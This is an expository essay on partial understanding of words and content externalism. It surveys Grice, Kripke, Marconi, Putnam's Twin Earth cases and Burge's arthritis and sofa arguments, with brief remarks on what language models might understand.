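# Partial understanding of words: whether speakers who half-grasp a word still think with it, and what follows for machines

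## What are word meaning, concept and intentional state?

A speaker partially understands a word when they use it with some grasp of its conventional meaning but with gaps or errors. A word's conventional meaning is its meaning in a language community, regardless of how much any one member knows of it. Philosophers of language and mind are interested in partial understanding because people who half-know a word still assert things with it and act on those assertions, and it is not obvious exactly what they believe. The same question now arises about language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text.

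Take a woman who says "my pan is aluminium". She knows that aluminium is a light, silvery metal and that manufacturers make pans, foil and drink cans from it. If someone laid out pieces of aluminium, magnesium, titanium and molybdenum on a table, she could not say by looking which was which. (Hilary Putnam used a similar case, with aluminium and molybdenum, in the 1970s.)

If the woman is sincere, she believes something about her pan. A belief is an intentional state, a mental state that is about something. Wishes and fears are intentional states too, and "intentional" here does not mean "on purpose". The content of an intentional state is what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains that people who believe or hope always believe or hope something, and that something is the content. English usually gives the content in a that-clause,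 as in "she believes that her pan is aluminium". If she instead hoped or doubted that her pan is aluminium, she would have a different state with the same content.

A concept is a component of content. The beliefs that the pan is aluminium and that aluminium is light share one component, which is whatever the word "aluminium" contributes to both. The extension of a word or concept is everything it applies to. For "aluminium", that is all the aluminium there is, whether in pans, aircraft or compounds underground.

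Concepts differ from extensions, because two concepts can pick out the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) uses the example of Oedipus, who married Jocasta because he thought she was the queen of Thebes. He did not think she was his mother, although she was both. Only the difference between these two ways of thinking of her explains what he did. But if two concepts of a kind of stuff differ in extension, they are different concepts.

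Psychologists often use "concept" more loosely, to mean the information a person uses to sort things into categories. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. An automobile, for instance, is a better example of a vehicle than a rowboat is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that these experiments did not justify treating such rankings as the content of the concept. In the pan example, the woman probably pictures typical aluminium as shiny and thin, but it would be a mistake to assume without argument that this picture is her concept of aluminium.

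### What a word means and what a speaker means by it

A speaker can mean something by a word that the word does not conventionally mean. The standard account of speaker's meaning comes from the British philosopher H. P. Grice, who started from two uses of the verb "mean" in *Meaning* (1957). If spots on someone's skin mean measles, it is a contradiction to add that he hasn't got measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but one can add without contradiction that the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is not full. Somebody means something by the rings, but not by the spots.

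Grice then asked what it takes for a person to mean something. He proposed that a speaker means something when she intends to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. To ask what she meant is to ask what effect she intended, which for an ordinary statement is a belief. Intending to produce a belief is not enough on its own. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect its owner, has not told the detective anything, since his plan works only if the detective does not notice his intention. Making the intention obvious is not enough either. When Herod shows Salome the head of St John the Baptist, he wants her to see that he wants her to believe John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever he wanted.

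Grice noted that what a speaker means on one occasion may differ from the standard meaning of her words. He was sympathetic to the view that an expression's standard meaning derives from what people mean by it on particular occasions, though he called this controversial. He also observed that hearers take a speaker to intend what people normally convey with her words unless they have a good reason to conclude otherwise, such as that she never knew the general usage or had forgotten it.

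The woman with the pan tells a guest that it is aluminium and intends him to believe something as a result. By the default rule, she intends him to believe that the pan is aluminium. She does not quite fit Grice's case of the speaker who never knew the general usage, because she knows a fair amount of it, and his remark does not cover a person who knows half. His account also has a more basic limit. It explains her meaning through the belief she intends to produce, so it presupposes that her intention already has a definite content, and that content is what is in doubt.

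Saul Kripke built on Grice's distinction in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). In one of his examples, also discussed in the lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, a burglar tells his partner that the cops are around the corner. His words mean that the police are around the corner, but he means that the two of them should leave at once. He understands his words and relies on his partner to understand them too, so this kind of difference between what a speaker means and what the words mean involves no ignorance.

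Reference is the relation between an expression and the particular thing it stands for. Kripke's main contrast is between the semantic referent and the speaker's referent. The semantic referent is the thing that the conventions of the language pick out in the circumstances. The speaker's referent is the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent. Suppose a guest at a party looks towards a man with a glass and says "The man over there drinking champagne is happy tonight". The man is the speaker's referent even if he is a teetotaller and his glass contains sparkling water. If one other man over there is drinking champagne where the guest cannot see his glass, that other man is the semantic referent, although the guest is thinking of the teetotaller.

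The woman could make a mistake like the guest's by pointing at a steel pan and saying "that aluminium pan is clean". The steel pan would be her speaker's referent. A metallurgist in a hurry could make the same mistake, because it is about the pan and not the word. Partial understanding raises a similar but harder question about which general concept a speaker has in mind in using a word. This is the intended concept, and it may or may not match the word's conventional meaning. The guest can show which man he meant by pointing at him, but the woman has no comparable way to show which concept she intends, so other people have to work it out from what she says and does.

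### Three questions about the woman with the pan

Three questions about a speaker who half-grasps a word are easy to confuse: whether she has any intentional state, which concept that state contains, and whether she understands the word.

There is good evidence that she has an intentional state. Someone once told her that acidic food reacts with aluminium, so she cooks tomato sauce in a different pan. The natural explanation is that she believes something about this pan and wants something for her sauce. If a recorder played her voice saying "my pan is aluminium", the sentence would have the same conventional meaning, but the recorder would believe nothing. We therefore credit the woman with a belief because of how the sentence fits with the rest of what she does and infers, not because the sentence is meaningful by itself.

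It does not follow that her belief contains the concept of aluminium. It might instead contain a coarse-grained concept, which covers things that the public vocabulary separates. Hers might cover any light, silvery metal that people make pans from. Suppose the shop sold her a titanium pan by mistake. Her belief is then false if it contains the concept of aluminium, but true if it contains the coarser one. She says the same words and keeps tomatoes out of the pan in both cases, so we can tell from her behaviour that she believes something, but not which of these two things she believes.

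Her reaction to a metallurgist's correction may not settle the question, because philosophers disagree about what such reactions prove. The best-known dispute is over Tyler Burge's patient, who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* lists Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal among those who deny that the patient's belief has the content his community would give it.

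Having a concept is not the same as understanding a particular word for it. A metallurgist in Shanghai who speaks no English has the concept of aluminium and knows far more about the metal than the woman does, yet he does not understand the English word "aluminium". The woman's grasp of the word is patchy even if her belief contains the concept of aluminium. If her belief contains the coarser concept instead, she still partly understands the word, because she knows that it is the name of a metal and roughly what people use the metal for.

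### Inferential and referential competence

People understand words to different degrees and in different ways, so a plain yes or no is a poor answer to whether someone understands a word. In *On the Structure of Lexical Competence* (1995), the Italian philosopher Diego Marconi held that the ability to use words draws on two kinds of knowledge, one of how words relate to other words and one of how they relate to the world through perception. In his book *Lexical Competence* (1997), he raised the question of what it is to understand words for both people and computer systems.

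Inferential competence is the ability to connect a word with other words, for example by defining it, paraphrasing it or drawing conclusions from sentences that contain it. Referential competence is the ability to connect a word with the things it applies to, as when someone calls a horse "horse" or looks in a drawer and says whether it contains any spoons.

An older problem in formal semantics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, helps to show why one ability does not supply the other. Rudolf Carnap had proposed to capture relations between words by rules that he called meaning postulates. One of them, in logical notation, is

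∀x (bachelor(x) → ¬married(x)),

or in words, nothing that is a bachelor is married. Barbara Partee argued in 1981 that such rules exclude some interpretations of the words without ever narrowing them down to the one that speakers intend. It is easy to see how this happens. Let "married" apply to married people and let "bachelor" apply to teapots. No teapot is married, so the rule holds. More rules would exclude the teapots, but rules of this sort only ever connect words with words, and Partee concluded that fixing the intended interpretation also requires some connection between language and the world.

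Marconi holds that the two competences are independent, and that most speakers have both in proportions that vary from word to word. A zoologist can usually draw more conclusions from the word "manatee" than a layman can, but someone who has spent her life among manatees may be better than a bookish zoologist at recognising one. Many people know that an aardvark is an African mammal that eats ants but could not pick one out at a zoo. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) compares this kind of knowledge with what a language model can learn from text alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise treats inferential competence as the easier of the two to credit to such models.

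The woman with the pan has fair inferential competence with "aluminium" but little referential competence. She can conclude from "it's aluminium" that the thing is metal and light, but she cannot sort the samples on the table. A scrapyard worker might have the opposite abilities. He sorts aluminium from steel and zinc by weight, colour and a magnet, but he could not say whether it is an element or an alloy, or what it is extracted from. It is not obvious which of them understands the word better, and describing what each can do is more informative.

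Psychologists test the two abilities with separate tasks. *Referential naming* starts from a picture, and *inferential naming* starts from a description in words. *Referential and inferential production across the lifespan* describes how Fargier and Laganaro recorded electrical activity in the brain while people produced words either from pictures or from written definitions, such as "Animal from which we obtain honey" for "bee". The tasks differ in how the speaker arrives at the word, but share the later stage of turning it into sounds.

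The stronger evidence for independence comes from people with brain damage. Some patients lose much of their referential competence but keep their inferential competence intact, while others show the reverse pattern. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. The reverse pattern makes it much less likely that patients lose the ability to name things from sight simply because naming is the harder task and the first to suffer from any damage. In his 2017 review, *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence*, Calzavarini concludes that the data from patients support a double dissociation. In a later article, *Inferential and referential competence*, however, he finds the neural basis of inferential processing puzzling and proposes new experiments on it.

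### Externalism and internalism

Marconi's theory describes what an individual can do with a word. It determines neither what the word means in the public language nor whether the woman's belief contains the concept of aluminium or a coarser one. Philosophers approach the question about her belief through a more general disagreement about what determines the content of a mental state.

Externalism is the view that content depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such content to sunburn, a skin condition that counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. An externalist can therefore hold that the woman's belief contains the concept of aluminium because of the metal in her environment or the way other English speakers use the word, even though she cannot tell aluminium from several other metals.

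Internalism is the view that what is inside the thinker fixes content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, internalists usually take "inside" to mean inside the body or the brain. Suppose the woman had an exact internal duplicate living among people who also apply "aluminium" to titanium and magnesium. An internalist would say the two women have the same concept.

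## What does a speaker mean by "aluminium" who cannot tell it from molybdenum?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used pairs of speakers much like the woman and her duplicate to argue for externalism. His *Meaning and Reference* (1973) starts with two assumptions that he thought philosophers had accepted without argument. One is that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state. (Putnam counted memories and beliefs as psychological states, so a speaker can know a meaning without always having it in mind.) The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to, so words with the same meaning have the same extension.

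Together, the assumptions imply that a speaker's psychological state fixes what her words apply to:

same psychological state → same meaning → same extension.

Putnam set out to describe two speakers who are in the same psychological state but whose words differ in extension. If such a pair is possible, at least one of the assumptions is false.

### Aluminium on Twin Earth

Putnam's examples involve Twin Earth, an imaginary planet that is just like Earth except in a few respects. Its people even speak English. For the aluminium example, Putnam supposed that only an expert can tell aluminium pots and pans from molybdenum ones. He also supposed that molybdenum is as common on Twin Earth as aluminium is on Earth, and that aluminium is as rare there as molybdenum is here. The two names are switched as well, so the pans that people on Twin Earth call "aluminium" are made of molybdenum, and their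 word for aluminium is "molybdenum".

Oscar on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth know no metallurgy. Both think of "aluminium" as the name of a silvery metal that is good for pans. Putnam held that their psychological states may be identical when they use the word. Yet Oscar's word applies to aluminium, and Twin Oscar's applies to molybdenum. If Oscar travelled to Twin Earth and called a molybdenum pan "aluminium", he would be wrong, but Twin Oscar would be right to call it that. Their shared psychological state cannot explain this difference, so it does not determine the extension of their word.

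Putnam's conclusion applies to each man's own version of his language, or *idiolect*, as well as to the public languages of the two planets. Briscoe (2006) points out in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning* that it is a truism that two communities can use the same word with different meanings while two of their members are alike inside. One of those members might not even know the word. Putnam made the more controversial claim that the word has a different extension in Oscar's idiolect than in Twin Oscar's.

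### Water in 1750

Putnam's more famous example is about water. On Twin Earth, the liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes is also called "water", but it has a long chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can distinguish it from H₂O. He then moved the story back to about 1750, when a typical speaker on either planet did not know what the local liquid was made of. Oscar on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue, but Putnam held that Oscar's word already applied to H₂O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ.

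Putnam argued that "water" kept its meaning when chemists learned to tell the two liquids apart, although it might seem more natural to say that the word applied to both in 1750 and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. His argument relied on how people explain such a word. Someone who points to a glass and says "this liquid is water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. She also assumes that this stuff is what her community usually calls "water", and she will withdraw the explanation if the glass turns out to contain gin. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of scientific work, so somebody who called XYZ "water" in 1750 made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. Later chemists could avoid that mistake because they had learned more about the liquid.

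Putnam also stated the idea in terms of possible worlds, or ways that things could have been. For every possible world W and every x in W,

x is water ↔ x is the same liquid as the stuff we refer to as "this" in the actual world.

The phrase "in the actual world" is essential. If it were replaced with "in W", water in each world would be whatever liquid the glass contained there, and XYZ would be water in a world where XYZ filled the glass. On Putnam's version, XYZ is not water in any world. He concluded that "water" has something in common with indexicals, words such as "I" and "here" that pick out different things depending on who is speaking and where, because water is whatever is relevantly similar to the water around here.

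In the aluminium example, unlike the water example, only some speakers in each community would confuse the two substances, and the others could correct them. There were no experts on water in 1750, so neither Oscar could have asked one. But a metallurgist from Earth could easily discover that the pans on Twin Earth are molybdenum, and one from Twin Earth could just as easily discover that the pans on Earth are aluminium.

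### Elms and beeches

Putnam's third example comes from ordinary life. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but he maintained that "elm" in his idiolect applied to all elms and nothing else, as it does in anyone else's, and that "beech" applied to all beeches. He admitted that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, so he found it incredible that a difference between his concepts could explain why the two words applied to different trees.

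Someone might still insist that Putnam's psychological state differs between "elm" and "beech". Putnam replied by imagining a Twin Earth where the two words are switched and where he has a double, identical to him molecule for molecule. The double has the same sensations and the same words running through his head, but he means beech when he says "elm". Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

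The examples show only that the two assumptions cannot both be true. One could still hold that a meaning is something in the speaker's mind and give up the idea that it determines extension. We normally treat "I" this way, since it means the same for every English speaker even though each uses it for a different person. Putnam instead kept the link between meaning and extension and denied that meanings are mental. To support this choice, he supposed that "water" means the same on both planets and that people on Twin Earth then start to pronounce their word "quaxel". A change of sound is not in itself a change of meaning, so "water" and "quaxel" would mean the same although they name different liquids. Putnam found this very hard to believe, and thought one might just as well say that "elm" in his idiolect means the same as "beech" in someone else's.

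This is a reason to prefer one use of the word "meaning", and a philosopher with a different theoretical purpose could resist it. The argument about extension does not depend on which use we prefer.

### Are the two metals really so alike?

Putnam only supposed that molybdenum pans are hard to tell from aluminium ones. He said this could be true for all he knew, and that his knowledge of what the two words mean did not rule it out.

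In reality it is false. The Royal Society of Chemistry describes molybdenum as a shiny, silvery metal with a density of 10.2 grams per cubic centimetre and a melting point of 2622 °C. The figures for aluminium are about 2.7 and 660. The difference in melting point would rarely matter to a cook, but a molybdenum pan would weigh nearly four times as much as an aluminium pan of the same size and shape. Molybdenum would also be awkward to make into pans, because its melting point is so high that manufacturers sell it as a grey powder and form many items by compressing the powder at very high pressure.

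These facts cause trouble for the example as Putnam told it. If the pans on Twin Earth were so much heavier, Twin Oscar would probably think of "aluminium" as a heavy metal while Oscar thought of it as a light one, so they would no longer be in the same psychological state.

The argument still works because it needs only one possible pair of speakers who are alike inside but whose words differ in extension. We could choose two people who have never lifted a pan of either metal and who know "aluminium" only as the name of some silvery metal. We could also replace molybdenum with an imaginary metal that matches aluminium in both weight and appearance. *In Defense of Semantic Externalism* (Raatikainen 2020) makes the same point about water and XYZ. Raatikainen argues that anyone who denies that such a case is possible must claim that two substances can never differ unless people can observe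 a difference between them, and very few philosophers would now accept that. Putnam's example of elms and beeches needs no such change, since he really could not tell them apart.

### The division of linguistic labour

Putnam explained the aluminium and elm examples by what he called the *division of linguistic labour*, which he illustrated with gold. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and others can test whether a ring is really gold. Most people who wear a gold ring care whether it is real, but it would be a waste of effort for each of them to learn the test. Putnam inferred that everyone to whom gold matters has to learn the word "gold", but only some of them have to learn how to recognise the metal, because the rest can rely on them. The community can therefore tell what is gold even though most of its members cannot. He compared words of this kind to a steamship, which takes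 many people to operate, and contrasted them with a hammer, which one person can use alone.

Putnam thought that some words, such as "chair", do not work this way, and that "water" did not before the rise of chemistry. Now most adults can recognise water under normal conditions and probably know that it is H₂O, but few could distinguish it from a liquid that closely resembled it. Putnam expected this kind of dependence to spread as societies become more specialised and science advances.

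Putnam then hypothesized that every linguistic community has at least some words whose criteria only some speakers know, and which the others can use only because they cooperate with those speakers. He hoped sociolinguists would investigate this. The claim is modest, since one such word in each language would make it true. He supported it with familiar English examples rather than a survey of languages.

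The British philosopher Platts, in *Kind Words and Understanding*, uses the hypothesis to explain why a man's use of "gold" need not be arbitrary even if he cannot say what makes something gold. When someone disagrees with him, he can defend his use by asking an expert. Platts also warns against confusing the division of labour with the dependence on samples in the water example, because either can occur without the other. A community in which everyone was an expert physicist would not need to divide the labour, but its word "gold" could still depend on samples of the metal. And people rely on legal experts for words that have nothing to do with samples.

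### Does an ordinary speaker understand these words?

Some critics think Putnam misdescribed what an ordinary speaker understands. Raatikainen attributes one version of this objection to John Searle, Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Jason Stanley, who say that someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech has not completely grasped the meaning of "elm". If they are right, Putnam's examples do not count against the assumption about knowing a meaning, because neither Putnam nor the two Oscars would know the meanings of the words.

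Raatikainen finds it unnatural to conclude that only experts understand everyday words such as "tiger" and "gold". More importantly, he thinks the complaint misses the point, which is whether a speaker with a partial grasp of a word can still refer to the right things. If Putnam asks someone what elm leaves look like, he is plausibly asking about elms and only elms, and his ignorance is why he needs to ask.

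The second reply is better. A critic can soften the first conclusion by saying that understanding comes in degrees and most people understand "gold" well enough for daily life. The question about elm leaves is harder to explain away, because a botanist who described beech leaves would have given Putnam a wrong answer. But this reply supports only the claim about reference. Putnam could still have understood "elm" poorly, and even, in a demanding sense, not known what the word meant.

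A different complaint, from Briscoe, is that Putnam underestimated ordinary speakers. Putnam wrote that the average speaker acquires nothing that fixes the extension of a word like "gold", and that only the state of the whole community fixes it. Briscoe argues that a speaker can fix the extension for herself by intending to apply "gold" to a thing if and only if it has the same underlying structure as typical samples of gold. She needs experts to recognise what falls in the extension, but not to give her word that extension. Briscoe thinks Putnam confused these two roles because he used "fix" and "determine" both for finding out what a word applies to and for making it apply.

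Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, draw a similar distinction, although they are externalists and believe they are defending Putnam. Deference, in this debate, means letting other speakers settle what one's word applies to. They argue that the gold passage describes the more ordinary practice of relying on other people for knowledge. They also doubt that anyone can say which experts would settle what a word applies to. The world's leading authority on a subject may speak no English, and it is hard to see how that person could affect the meaning of an English word. An expert who does speak English may still misuse the word. If we count only the experts who use it correctly, something other than their say-so must already have made that use correct. Raatikainen, who has a related reservation, thinks a speaker's reference depends on the earlier users who passed the word down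 to her, not on the experts of her own day.

These objections weaken the claim that experts fix extensions, but they do not restore the assumptions that Putnam attacked. On Briscoe's account, "aluminium" still applies to different metals for Oscar and Twin Oscar, because the samples around them differ in structure. His account also suits aluminium better than elms. The woman with the pan owns a sample, and she can intend her word to cover whatever is the same metal as her pan. Putnam could have walked past a row of elms and beeches without knowing which were the elms. Something still has to connect his intention with elms, and the obvious candidate is how other people use the word.

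### Which concept do the two Oscars share?

The aluminium example concerns the extension of a word and leaves open which concept is part of Oscar's belief that his pan is aluminium. Putnam's premise was that Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same psychological state, which raises the question of what concept they share. It can hardly be the concept of aluminium or of molybdenum, since Twin Oscar may never have come across the first, nor Oscar the second. One candidate is a coarser concept that covers both metals. Putnam's remark that his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech raises the same difficulty. If he was right, that concept was not of elms alone, even though his word "elm" applied only to elms.

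Whether the two Oscars share a psychological state depends on what counts as one. Raatikainen notes that Putnam's premise is about "narrow" states, which a person shares with any exact internal duplicate. Some states that are not narrow do fix an extension, such as Oscar's intention to refer to water, which Twin Oscar does not have. An externalist can say the same of beliefs, so that the two men believe different things about their pans and need not share a concept of the metal. Wagner, in a French introduction to John McDowell's work on Putnam, cites the suggestion that Putnam need only have applied to mental states what he already held about the world's contribution to meaning. In 1973 Putnam applied it only to words and treated the two Oscars' psychological states as the same.

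## Can someone think about arthritis while misunderstanding the word?

In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to beliefs. He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that the arthritis in his wrists and fingers hurts more than the arthritis in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. The patient also believes, falsely, that he now has arthritis in his thigh.

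When he tells his doctor this, the doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he cannot have it in his thigh. He could have found this definition in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

Burge then changed the story. Suppose the patient's life had been physically the same from birth until he tells the doctor about his thigh. He has the same diseases and pains, and he hears and says the same words at the same times. In both versions he picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody ever told him whether it could apply to a thigh. The only difference is that in the second version, doctors, dictionary-writers and well-informed laymen also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, so the patient's use of the word is correct.

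Burge held that in the second version the man lacks some, and probably all, of the beliefs about arthritis that he has in the first. "Arthritis" does not mean arthritis in that community, no other word he knows means it, and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the concept. His belief about his thigh is a different belief, about a wider class of ailments, and it may be true.

The argument can be set out like this:

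1. The patient has beliefs that contain the concept of arthritis, although he misunderstands the word.
2. He could have had the same bodily history, experiences and behaviour in a community where "arthritis" also covered ailments outside the joints.
3. In that community he would have had no beliefs that contain the concept of arthritis.
4. So what is inside a person does not by itself fix the content of their beliefs.

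The doctor's correction doesn't cause the difference, because the two stories are compared only up to the moment before it, while they still match. Burge noted that the argument would work even if the patient had died as soon as he reported his fear.

Premise 1 is the most open to dispute. Premise 2 requires only that the story be coherent, and premise 3 is hard to deny once we accept the story. If the patient in the second community were thinking about arthritis in our sense, he would be wrong about his thigh, even though everyone around him, including his doctor, uses the word just as he does.

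The philosopher Åsa Wikforss has nevertheless challenged premise 3. She suggests, as Sawyer (2003) reports in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, that the two communities might have different theories of one disease. The second community could even be ours in the future, after researchers discover that arthritis affects ligaments too. Sawyer replies that Burge stipulated that "arthritis" in the patient's community correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. People inside a community may be unable to tell whether a speaker has misunderstood a word or found a better theory, but someone who invents a thought experiment can decide which it is.

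### From words to beliefs

In *Other Bodies* (1982), Burge explained how his conclusion went beyond Putnam's. He began with a difference that an internalist can accept. Alfred believes of an apple in front of him that it is wholesome, and he is right. If it were replaced with an apple that looked identical but was rotten inside, he would be wrong. He would be thinking the same thing about a different apple, so the difference does not have to be in his mind.

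In *Other Bodies*, Burge argued that Adam, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth have different thoughts. Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. His double says the same words to himself but hopes for XYZ, which Burge called "twater". Putnam saw only a difference in extension here, but Burge located the difference in the that-clause, which also tells us how a person thinks of something. This is why we cannot freely swap words for the same thing inside a that-clause. Al may believe that many masts are made of aluminium without believing that many masts are made of the thirteenth element in the periodic table, although aluminium is the thirteenth element.

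Burge also extended the argument to many more words. Mohan Matthen, who reviewed Burge's collected papers for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains why "arthritis" is not like "water". Samples of water share an underlying structure, but arthritis is an assortment of diseases with only their symptoms in common. Matthen invents the word "n-water" for water found in North America. Nobody could teach this word by pointing to a glass and saying "stuff like that", because the listener would apply it to water from anywhere. Similarly, nothing in the patient's wrists limits the word "arthritis" to joints. English speakers limit it by a convention the patient does not know. If his belief is about arthritis anyway, part of its content depends on how other people use the word.

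Burge's other examples included "brisket" and "contract". Suppose a woman agrees over the phone to buy a neighbour's piano for £300 and then changes her mind. She knows that contracts bind both sides and that her contract at work gives her 25 days' holiday. But she thinks a contract has to be in writing, so she says that she and the neighbour have no contract. She is wrong, because English law treats most spoken agreements of this kind as contracts. In another community, lawyers might use "contract" only for written agreements and have a different word for spoken ones. Her double there would say the same thing and be right, even if she still owed the neighbour £300. The argument works whether a speaker uses a word too narrowly, as the woman does, or too widely, as the patient does with "arthritis". It also doesn't depend on the hidden structure of a substance, since a contract has none.

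### Why take the patient at his word?

Burge's case for premise 1 starts from ordinary reports of what people believe. A doctor describing the visit to a colleague would say that the patient thought he had arthritis in his thigh, and the colleague would not find this odd or loose. Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, calls the principle behind such reports "Disquotation". It holds, roughly, that someone who sincerely and competently says a sentence believes what it expresses. Frances guesses that hundreds of millions of English speakers use "arthritis" appropriately without knowing its definition. If people needed to know the definition to have the concept, then on the ordinary reading of the words none of these speakers would believe that arthritis occurs in hands.

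The patient's reaction to the doctor also supports premise 1. If he had meant some wider condition, he could have answered that his belief was true and he had only picked the wrong word. Instead he accepts that he was wrong. This is evidence of what he thinks he believed, although a critic could reply that people are not always right about that.

The patient also seems to share many beliefs with his doctor. Both believe that he has arthritis in his wrists and that it is painful. If the patient had a different concept, they would be talking past each other even about his wrists, and the doctor's remark about his thigh would not contradict anything he believed. Brian Loar, an internalist, has argued, however, that the doctor's belief that arthritis is painful is quite different from the patient's. An externalist can agree that the doctor knows much more about the disease and draws more conclusions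 from the belief, and still say that they share it.

Burge's more basic reason was that the patient is committed to his community's usage. A broadly competent speaker normally accepts that the conventions of his language apply to what he says. He expects others to take "arthritis" in the usual way, and they may hold him to it. Burge thought this responsibility explains how a speaker's words can give the content of his belief even when he misunderstands some of them. This is a modest form of deference, because the patient need not have any particular expert in mind or have thought about who decides what "arthritis" means.

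Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, develops a similar idea into a general theory. According to Greenberg, most theories of content assume that thinking with a concept means exercising an ability, such as drawing certain inferences or sorting things into the right categories. He proposes instead that a belief contains a concept if the thinker is answerable to a standard associated with it. A person can be answerable to a standard he can't meet, so the patient can think with the concept of arthritis and still misapply it. Greenberg goes further than Burge's example requires, because he thinks people can have thoughts containing concepts that nobody fully grasps. In those cases there is no better-informed speaker to defer to, so something other than deference must make the thinker answerable to one standard rather than another.

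Several internalists have argued that the ordinary reports must be wrong. Frances states their argument with a teenager called Alf, who has picked up the word "arthritis" and believes that his Uncle Bob had it, but doesn't know that it has anything to do with joints. Alf later learns at medical school what arthritis is. He wrongly concludes that the word has two meanings, as "bank" does, and that his uncle had the other condition. He now says both "Uncle Bob had arthritis" and "Uncle Bob didn't have arthritis". He is confused but not irrational, so it seems that he must be using two concepts. The one he learned at medical school is the concept of arthritis, so the one he already had must be different, and as a teenager he had no beliefs containing the concept of arthritis. If Alf had none then, it is hard to see how Burge's patient could have any.

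Frances thinks the argument is flawed. Someone who does not know that gold is the element with atomic number 79 could easily be led to think that "gold" has two meanings. If being open to this confusion showed that a person lacked the concept, very few people would have beliefs about gold. He attributes the puzzle mainly to people using the word "concept" in different ways.

Externalists have another way to limit what they concede. Even if Alf has two concepts because he thinks of the disease in two ways, both could have the same extension, just as Oedipus's two ways of thinking about Jocasta were about the same woman. The teenager's concept would then apply only to arthritis, while the concept of a double in the other community would also apply to ailments in the thigh. Their concepts would still differ because of the people around them. Externalists would have to give up only the claim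 that a half-informed speaker thinks of arthritis exactly as a doctor does.

### Other ways to describe the patient

Anyone who rejects premise 1 has to describe the patient's state of mind in some other way, and Burge considered several attempts. Some critics say the patient has a wider concept, "tharthritis", which also covers the ailment in his thigh. Others say he understands the word too poorly to have any definite belief.

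Burge conceded that a bad enough misunderstanding rules out the ordinary report of what someone believes, as when someone thinks that an orangutan is a fruit drink. But he denied that the patient's misunderstanding is that bad. The patient uses "arthritis" correctly almost all the time, and his doctor understands at once what he fears. If his belief about his thigh were indefinite, it would also be hard to deny that his beliefs about his wrists were, since he uses the same word for the disease there. Yet nobody has any trouble saying what those beliefs are.

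Another suggestion is that the patient is wrong only about the word "arthritis", which he thinks applies to the ailment in his thigh. On this view, what he believes about the thigh itself is vaguer and possibly true, such as that it has the same sort of disease as his wrists. Burge agreed that the patient is wrong about the word, but argued that this doesn't stop him from being wrong about his thigh too. The end of the story supports Burge, because the patient goes on to ask what might be wrong with his thigh. If he had learned only a fact about English, he could have kept his opinion about his thigh and looked for a better word.

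McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, defends a more careful redescription, on which the patient's belief is *de re*, or about a thing however he thinks of it. The report then means that, as regards arthritis, the patient believes he has it in his thigh. The report specifies which condition he has in mind but not how he thinks of it, which might be as "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'". In the other community this description would pick out the wider class of ailments, so McKinsey can also explain why the patient there has no belief about arthritis. He argues that the patient's actual belief cannot contain the concept of arthritis, because the patient does not hold the absurd belief that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh.

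Burge had already rejected this reading. According to McKinsey, he gave two reasons. The first was that we cannot replace "arthritis" in the report with just any expression that picks out the same disease. The second was that the word captures the patient's own point of view, since he thinks of the condition in his thigh that it is arthritis. McKinsey answers that the first reason assumes what is in dispute, and that we can take the second to mean that the patient has two things in mind, arthritis and the condition in his thigh, and thinks they are the same.

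McKinsey's replies show that Burge did not rule out the *de re* reading, but they do not establish that reading. McKinsey's argument for it assumes that "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" are interchangeable in a report of someone's belief. Burge denied this, and Sawyer agrees with him that a person can coherently doubt that two expressions mean the same. If so, the patient can believe he has arthritis in his thigh without believing he has inflamed joints there.

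### The man who doubts what sofas are for

The patient and the woman with the piano both lack information that a dictionary could supply, so one might reply that the argument depends entirely on ignorance of language, and that the content of a speaker's beliefs would not depend on other people if the speaker knew the language properly. Burge's *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986) contains a different kind of case, which Sawyer describes in detail. A man called A learned the word "sofa" in the normal way, can recognise sofas reliably, and knows what everyone says about them. But he begins to suspect that sofas are works of art or religious objects, not furniture for sitting on. He proposes reasonable tests of this theory, and we may suppose that they prove him wrong.

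Burge then imagined a man called B with the same physical history as A. In B's surroundings, the things that look like sofas are works of art or religious objects, which Burge called "safos". Most of them would collapse if someone sat on them. Everyone else knows this, but B wrongly assumes that other people regard safos as furniture, and he comes to doubt that they are right. B is therefore right about the objects and wrong about what his neighbours think, the reverse of A. Although the two men are alike inside, A's beliefs are about sofas and B's are not, because B has never come across a sofa.

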